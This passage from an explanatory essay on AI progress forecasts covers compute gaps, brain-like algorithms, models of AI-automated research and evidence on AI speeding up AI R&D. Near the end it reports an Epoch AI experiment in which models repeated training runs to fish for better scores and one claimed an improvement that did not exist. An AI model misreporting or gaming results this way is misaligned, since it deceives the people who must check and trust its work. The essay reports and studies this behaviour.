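Byrnes also doubts a much higher figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in early 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. That rate would produce a 16,000-fold improvement over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and loses some efficiency because the chips have to communicate. If better programming then recovers that efficiency, the recovery might count as algorithmic progress even though the growth in compute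 already includes it. But Amodei was giving a rate for 2025, and may have thought progress was slower before.

Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and isn't an expert. One critic listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser that may double efficiency by itself. Another argued that reinforcement learning does count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one that wasn't. The boundary between data and algorithms is also unclear. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself, so its algorithm produced its own training data.

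Whether a saving comes from an algorithm or from data matters for the comparison with the brain, though not for predicting training compute. Children learn efficiently without reading trillions of filtered tokens or imitating a larger model's answers. If most recent savings come from those sources, the trend could reach 10^24 FLOP without researchers finding anything like the brain's method, or it could stall when the sources run out. If only learning algorithms bring AI closer to that method, and they improve by 30 percent a year, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take about 35 years to close.

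### From a brain-like algorithm to a trained system

Byrnes thinks progress could come much faster if researchers understood the brain's learning algorithm. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he asks how long they would then take to turn it into transformative AI.

Developers would first have to make a new algorithm fast and reliable on large numbers of chips. For comparison, Byrnes notes that deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to the billion-parameter language model OpenAI had by 2019. The main programming tools and the first specialised Google chips came in 2015 and 2016. He expects a new algorithm to need only three to six years, because the data centres, investors and trained engineers already exist.

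The training run itself would take about 140 days. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft system, with about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so at the same speed

10^24 FLOP ÷ (10^23 FLOP per 14 days) = 140 days

The system would have to go through about 80 seconds of experience every second. This might not be possible, because a brain-like learner has to take in much of its experience in order, and its parts have to exchange signals constantly. One estimate of the brain's internal communication implied that supercomputers in 2015 couldn't even keep up with a brain. If that were still true, a training run could take decades.

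Byrnes replies that most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay within one chip. By his rough calculation, traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the total in that estimate. Chips are also about ten million times as fast as neurons, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, the machine could run 100 times as fast as the brain.

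He expects that, after many smaller experiments, one or two full training runs would be enough, each costing less than $10 million. A run that went wrong might not have to restart from the beginning. He puts the probability that the whole process would take less than ten years from the discovery of the algorithm above 25 percent.

Byrnes's estimate of the cost is better supported than his estimate of the time. Computation has become much cheaper since he wrote in 2021, so even a system that needed ten times the human lifetime figure might cost less than $10 million. His estimate of the engineering time rests on a single historical comparison. A learner that needed years of real conversation or physical practice also could not train in 140 days, though Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual worlds to provide most of the experience.

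The ten years start when researchers discover the algorithm, and the scenario doesn't include a date for that discovery. Critics point out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding it. They add that the success of language models is the main reason people expect human-level AI soon, so someone who doubts that language models will reach human level has little reason to expect another approach to do so within five or ten years.

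In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects an even more abrupt change. He guesses that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being far more capable than people after 0 to 30 person-years of further research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on progress in language models, the same advance takes researchers and AI systems millions of person-years of work.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump partly because of how he reads the history of machine learning. Researchers who try a new approach may quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows with the available data and hardware, or they may need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements. If language models improved only tenfold in efficiency in eight years, apart from the transformer and one correction, that favours the first possibility. A new approach might then become efficient almost as soon as it worked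 at all. He doesn't consider the evidence strong, and the 44-fold improvement in image recognition may support the second possibility.

A sudden jump to brain-level efficiency would have to be unusually large. Estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain over LSTMs when it appeared range from about 7-fold to 77-fold, while going from 10^28 to 10^24 FLOP in one step would take a 10,000-fold improvement. Byrnes would answer that the transformer was a better design within deep learning, whereas he has a different kind of learning in mind. No earlier replacement of one kind of AI by another is a good guide to the size of such a step, so the argument for a jump relies mainly on the brain as evidence.

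### Yudkowsky's case for a new paradigm

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's forecast was at best a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that if enough compute would eventually make existing methods work, researchers would probably find an approach that needs less compute before then. His argument doesn't require anyone to copy the brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of the original dispute, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner but rarely gave dates.

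His reasoning depends on there being more than one route to the same result. Suppose existing methods have a 30 percent chance of producing transformative AI by 2040, and a new approach independently has a 40 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 percent

If a new approach suddenly makes training much more efficient, a forecast that considers only existing methods will be too late, however carefully it estimates their progress. But nobody knows how likely researchers are to find such an approach. They have strong incentives to look, but that was also true in decades when they found little.

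In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander answers that no such paradigm shift had come by early 2026. Models had kept improving in ways forecasters could measure and extrapolate. He identifies only two breaks in the trends: the size of training runs began growing faster in about 2010, and the length of tasks AI can do began growing faster in about 2024. Cotra's forecast already included the first, and he considers the second too small to count. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for the general reasoning, because existing methods advanced much faster than Cotra had expected.

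*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives more weight to the second break, which came with reasoning models. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. One reader estimated that longer reasoning gave the field about two years of progress with almost no extra resources. By that estimate, the acceleration was real but much smaller than the one Byrnes describes.

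Later evidence mostly supports Alexander. In November 2026, OpenAI published how well its models predicted text after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published the same measure for Anthropic's models. Prediction error had fallen over time at both companies. This suggests that neither company had abandoned the basic method of learning to predict text, though the measure leaves out later stages of training, which may have changed in important ways.

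Some people who trust trends think the trends already include new paradigms. In their view, each algorithm improves with more compute up to a point, and then a better one takes over and keeps the overall trend going, as the transformer took over from LSTMs in language models when LSTMs began to fall behind. A future shift might then leave the rate of progress about the same. Sceptics see no clear reason why algorithms that work in very different ways should all fall on one trend line.

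### Attempts to learn from less data

Some groups are trying to make networks learn from amounts of data closer to what a person gets, and so far they have found partial savings. The BabyLM models and the ensembles trained by Kim and colleagues and by qlabs.sh still fall far short of a person, and the ensembles saved data mostly by using more compute. None of these results comes close to cutting training compute by several orders of magnitude.

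A small team could demonstrate such an improvement with little compute, at least for simple abilities. Suppose a new algorithm used 10^18 FLOP to match a standard model trained with 10^21. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one modern AI chip could run the new algorithm in about 17 minutes and train the standard model in about 12 days. Because the test takes so little compute, the longer researchers go without a result like this, the more likely it is that such an algorithm is hard to find. But some methods show their advantage only in large runs, so a small team could have one without knowing it.

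## How research done by AI changes the pace

The measured rates of algorithmic progress mostly come from years when people did the research. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, and each improvement in software would make it more capable. A gap that people would need a decade to close might then close in months. But closing it might take much longer if the research depends on something that AI labour can't supply.

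### A model of AI improving its own software

Davidson and Houlden, whose Forethought paper put the compute gap at 4 orders of magnitude, model what happens after an AI company automates its research. In their model, 30 AI systems replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Its supply of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software, meaning every improvement other than extra compute, including better algorithms and data.

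They assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far below 900 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, and because they all share the same chips. A simple calculation treats the two advantages separately:

30^0.3 (more researchers) × 30^0.5 (faster thinking) = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

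In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a tenfold speed-up in software alone. The same five people gave higher numbers when asked about each source of speed-up separately, and those numbers imply a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. They note that weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives.

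After the initial speed-up, progress can accelerate or slow down. The model's central formula is

pace of software progress ∝ (labour^α × compute^(1−α))^λ ÷ S^β

S is the level of software. The exponent α sets the importance of labour relative to compute, λ is below 1 to allow for duplicated effort, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Labour grows in proportion to S, because better software provides more research from the same chips. Compute is constant. The formula then simplifies to a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

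next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p = λα is the number of times the pace would double if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubled. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for p, with a median of 0.3. At the median, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by about 23 percent.

The other parameter, r = λα/β, is the return on research effort, or the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Its range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each takes about 3 percent less time than the one before, and if r is 2.4, about 11 percent less. If r is 0.6, each takes 15 percent longer.

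### How uncertain the returns are

The median of 1.2 starts from data on image recognition, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Eth and Davidson (2025) had used similar evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The later paper makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
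|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limit | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and r is close enough to 1 that any of them could determine whether progress speeds up. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the remaining steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

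### How the distance to the limit matters

Software can't improve forever, so the model reduces r by the same amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the software limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, with 2 to 6 for matching human learning and 4 to 10 for gains beyond it. They treat each order of magnitude as a year of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They also assume that software has been doubling every three months and has supplied half of all progress, with growth in compute supplying the rest. A year of overall progress would therefore take eight doublings from software alone.

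The table applies their formula, with an initial speed-up of 8 and a p of 0.3, to show how many years' worth of overall progress would fit into the first year after full automation. The column for 4 OOMs shows what would happen if no software could be more efficient than the brain.

| Starting value of r | Limit 4 OOMs away | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
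| 1.2 | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.4 | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 15 years |

The limit largely determines the outcome when returns are good, but it hardly matters when they are poor, because progress stalls well before reaching it. A forecaster who believes that AI can't learn more efficiently than the brain, and that the gap is 4 OOMs, has to rule out ten years' worth of software-driven progress in one year whatever the value of r, since only four years' worth remains.

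The model was run many times, with values drawn at random from their ranges, to combine all these uncertainties. At least three years of overall progress happened within one year in 57 percent of runs, and at least ten years' worth did in 18 percent. For progress within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. Because the model holds compute fixed, three years of overall progress means six years' worth of software progress.

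Two variants gave similar estimates of the chance of three years' progress in one year. One assumed that the company trains each new generation of AI from scratch, with shorter and shorter training runs. The other assumed that AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. This second variant raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18 to 32 percent, probably because it also assumed higher returns and a more distant limit.

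Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that readers shouldn't trust its exact numbers. In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson accepted a wider range for the limit as fair. Including more distant limits would make very fast progress more likely, while including limits closer than 6 orders of magnitude would make it less likely. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers discover a fundamentally different way of learning, or that current methods stop improving soon after automation.

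### Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude

A simpler calculation shows what automation could do to the compute gap. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, since log2(10,000) = 13.3. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, so at that pace

13.3 doublings × 6 months = 80 months

That is a little under seven years. If automated research went eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, the same doublings would take ten months.

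| Constant speed-up | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 2-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 8-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 32-fold | 5 weeks | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The full simulation instead measures software by how much parallel labour an improvement is worth. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable AI, which Davidson and Houlden consider more valuable than twice as many copies of the old one. In their units, software therefore doubles twice each time training efficiency doubles, or once every three months.

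The change of units makes no difference while the speed is constant, because there are twice as many doublings and each takes half as long. But the speed can change in the simulation. With the limit 11 OOMs away and a starting r of 1.2, the equivalent of 4 OOMs of training efficiency takes about eight months. With an r of 2.4 it takes about three months, and with 0.6 it takes more than twenty years. Progress in that last case is slower than the recent pace because companies have been adding researchers and compute, while the model assumes no new chips.

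The ten months begin when AI can replace every researcher at the company, and the calculation doesn't include an estimate of when that will happen. It also assumes that the company uses its gains to cut training compute. A company in a race would more likely keep its training runs large and aim for a more capable model. Perhaps nobody would then train a human-level system with 10^24 FLOP, even though the methods existed.

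### Whether experiments set the pace

The main objection to predictions of fast software progress is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. A company with 900 times as much labour and the same number of chips has 1/900 as much compute per unit of labour. Most of its AI researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, and call this an important assumption. The next table uses a standard economic formula to show how much research input, the combined effect of labour and compute, depends on this elasticity. The formula treats labour and compute as equally important at the start and ignores duplicated effort.

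| Elasticity | Research input with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 16-fold | about 500-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 240-fold | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, AI researchers could at most double the research input, however many there were, so an eightfold speed-up would be impossible. If it is 0.9, the limit would be too high to matter much at first.

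Evidence from the wider economy favours the objection. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machinery and buildings can replace workers, is usually estimated to be below 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that accelerating software progress would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM), a quarter of a 4-OOM gap. But researchers may depend less on chips than factory workers do on machines, because they can still plan better experiments when they have no spare chips.

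Researchers' own estimates, however, suggest that progress would fall by much less than compute. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40 percent. Davidson and Houlden's formula predicts a 50 percent slowdown for the same cut, or about 64 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. *AI 2027* also considered ways to get more from the same chips, such as running smaller experiments, choosing them better and wasting less compute on mistakes, and it forecast large speed-ups despite limited compute. The slowdown estimates are guesses about a modest shortage, though, and nobody has worked at a company where each researcher has hundreds of times less compute than today.

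Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, they found that labour could easily replace it. When they measured compute relative to the size of the leading models, they found that labour could hardly replace it at all. Which method is right depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, and the data can't show that.

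Davidson and Houlden argue that the same uncertainty supports their view. If only frontier-sized experiments matter, then recent growth in compute hasn't let companies run more of them, because the frontier runs grew too. Progress continued anyway, which suggests that it doesn't require a growing number of such experiments. But a steady number may be enough for progress at the old rate and still too few for eight times that rate, which weakens their reply.

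Limited compute for experiments is less of an obstacle when the goal is to reduce training compute. If a run of 10^28 FLOP occupies all of a company's chips for 100 days, a hundredth of those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in one day. As methods approach human efficiency, full-sized tests need far less compute, and a company could run thousands of them. The constraint is greatest at the start, when a human-level system still takes 10^28 FLOP and researchers have to guess from small models which methods will work on large ones.

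### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

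METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and the best models are close to full marks on many of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't check the judgement that AI was responsible. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* supports a different explanation, that Anthropic used more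 compute for experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can do that without making its final training runs grow any faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would imply if METR is right. She wrote the essay as a METR employee, but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Better software is only one source of progress. If software and compute used to contribute equally, and only software has sped up, then doubling the total requires software progress to triple:

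0.5 (compute) + 0.5 × 3 (software) = 2

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Because software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments, she squares that range and concludes that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

Squaring assumes an elasticity of 1, so her calculation can't test for a compute bottleneck. The staff's own figure allows a rough test. With an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times the labour would raise the research input only 1.8-fold, too little to triple software progress. But if the true acceleration is METR's lower figure of 1.4, software progress only had to become 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5. METR's own estimates therefore differ enough to leave the dispute open,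 and people's unreliable judgments of their own productivity add further uncertainty.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, because better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. Her essay's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A more cautious extrapolation from the same evidence would hold the new pace constant. If training efficiency now doubles three times as fast as Davidson and Houlden assumed, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take about 2.2 years to close. But METR measured rising capability, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling three times as fast.

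### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic also published its own estimate that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

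"Led", the second-highest level, means that the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude didn't do any category of work entirely on its own.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking even if the grades are too high, as they might be when one copy of Claude judges the work of another. But it measures who does the work, and Davidson and Houlden's model requires an estimate of how much faster the work gets done. If AI does a quarter of the tasks and people still do the rest at their old speed, the people may determine the pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a similar limit in an analysis of Anthropic's code output. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion,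 even instant coding could at most double the number of projects they finish.

Most tasks in a research company involve carrying out ideas that somebody already has, for example by writing and fixing code, preparing data, running experiments and reading the results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny adds that researchers had described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

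### Tests of whether AI can invent training methods

Closing a large compute gap probably requires new learning methods as well as faster work on existing ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that tests invention more directly. Epoch chose a training technique that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper describing it. Each had to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

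GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, or 35 percent by a more generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared results after equal time. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

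Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check every result from models that do this, which reduces the labour they save.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published technique, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, including Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. This part of the experiment tested execution, and the models had trouble with that too when the work involved a long series of uncertain experiments.

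One technique is a small sample, and the models that had to invent from scratch were no longer the latest when the results came out. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Still, two other cases support the same conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

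Public records of small-scale research show a similar split. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people found the deepest improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon as an example, a new rule for updating a network's parameters that cut training time by 21 percent. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements. Elsewhere, an AI system made one component of a protein-folding program run over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the AI system's strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

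These two kinds of improvement also affect the compute gap differently. Making a program run faster on a chip saves time and money but leaves the number of FLOP about the same, so it doesn't bring training closer to the human lifetime figure. A better learning rule can reach the same result with fewer operations. If AI automates execution first, people will be able to test their ideas faster, and progress along known lines of research should speed up. But someone, or some later AI, would still have to think of a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes has in mind.
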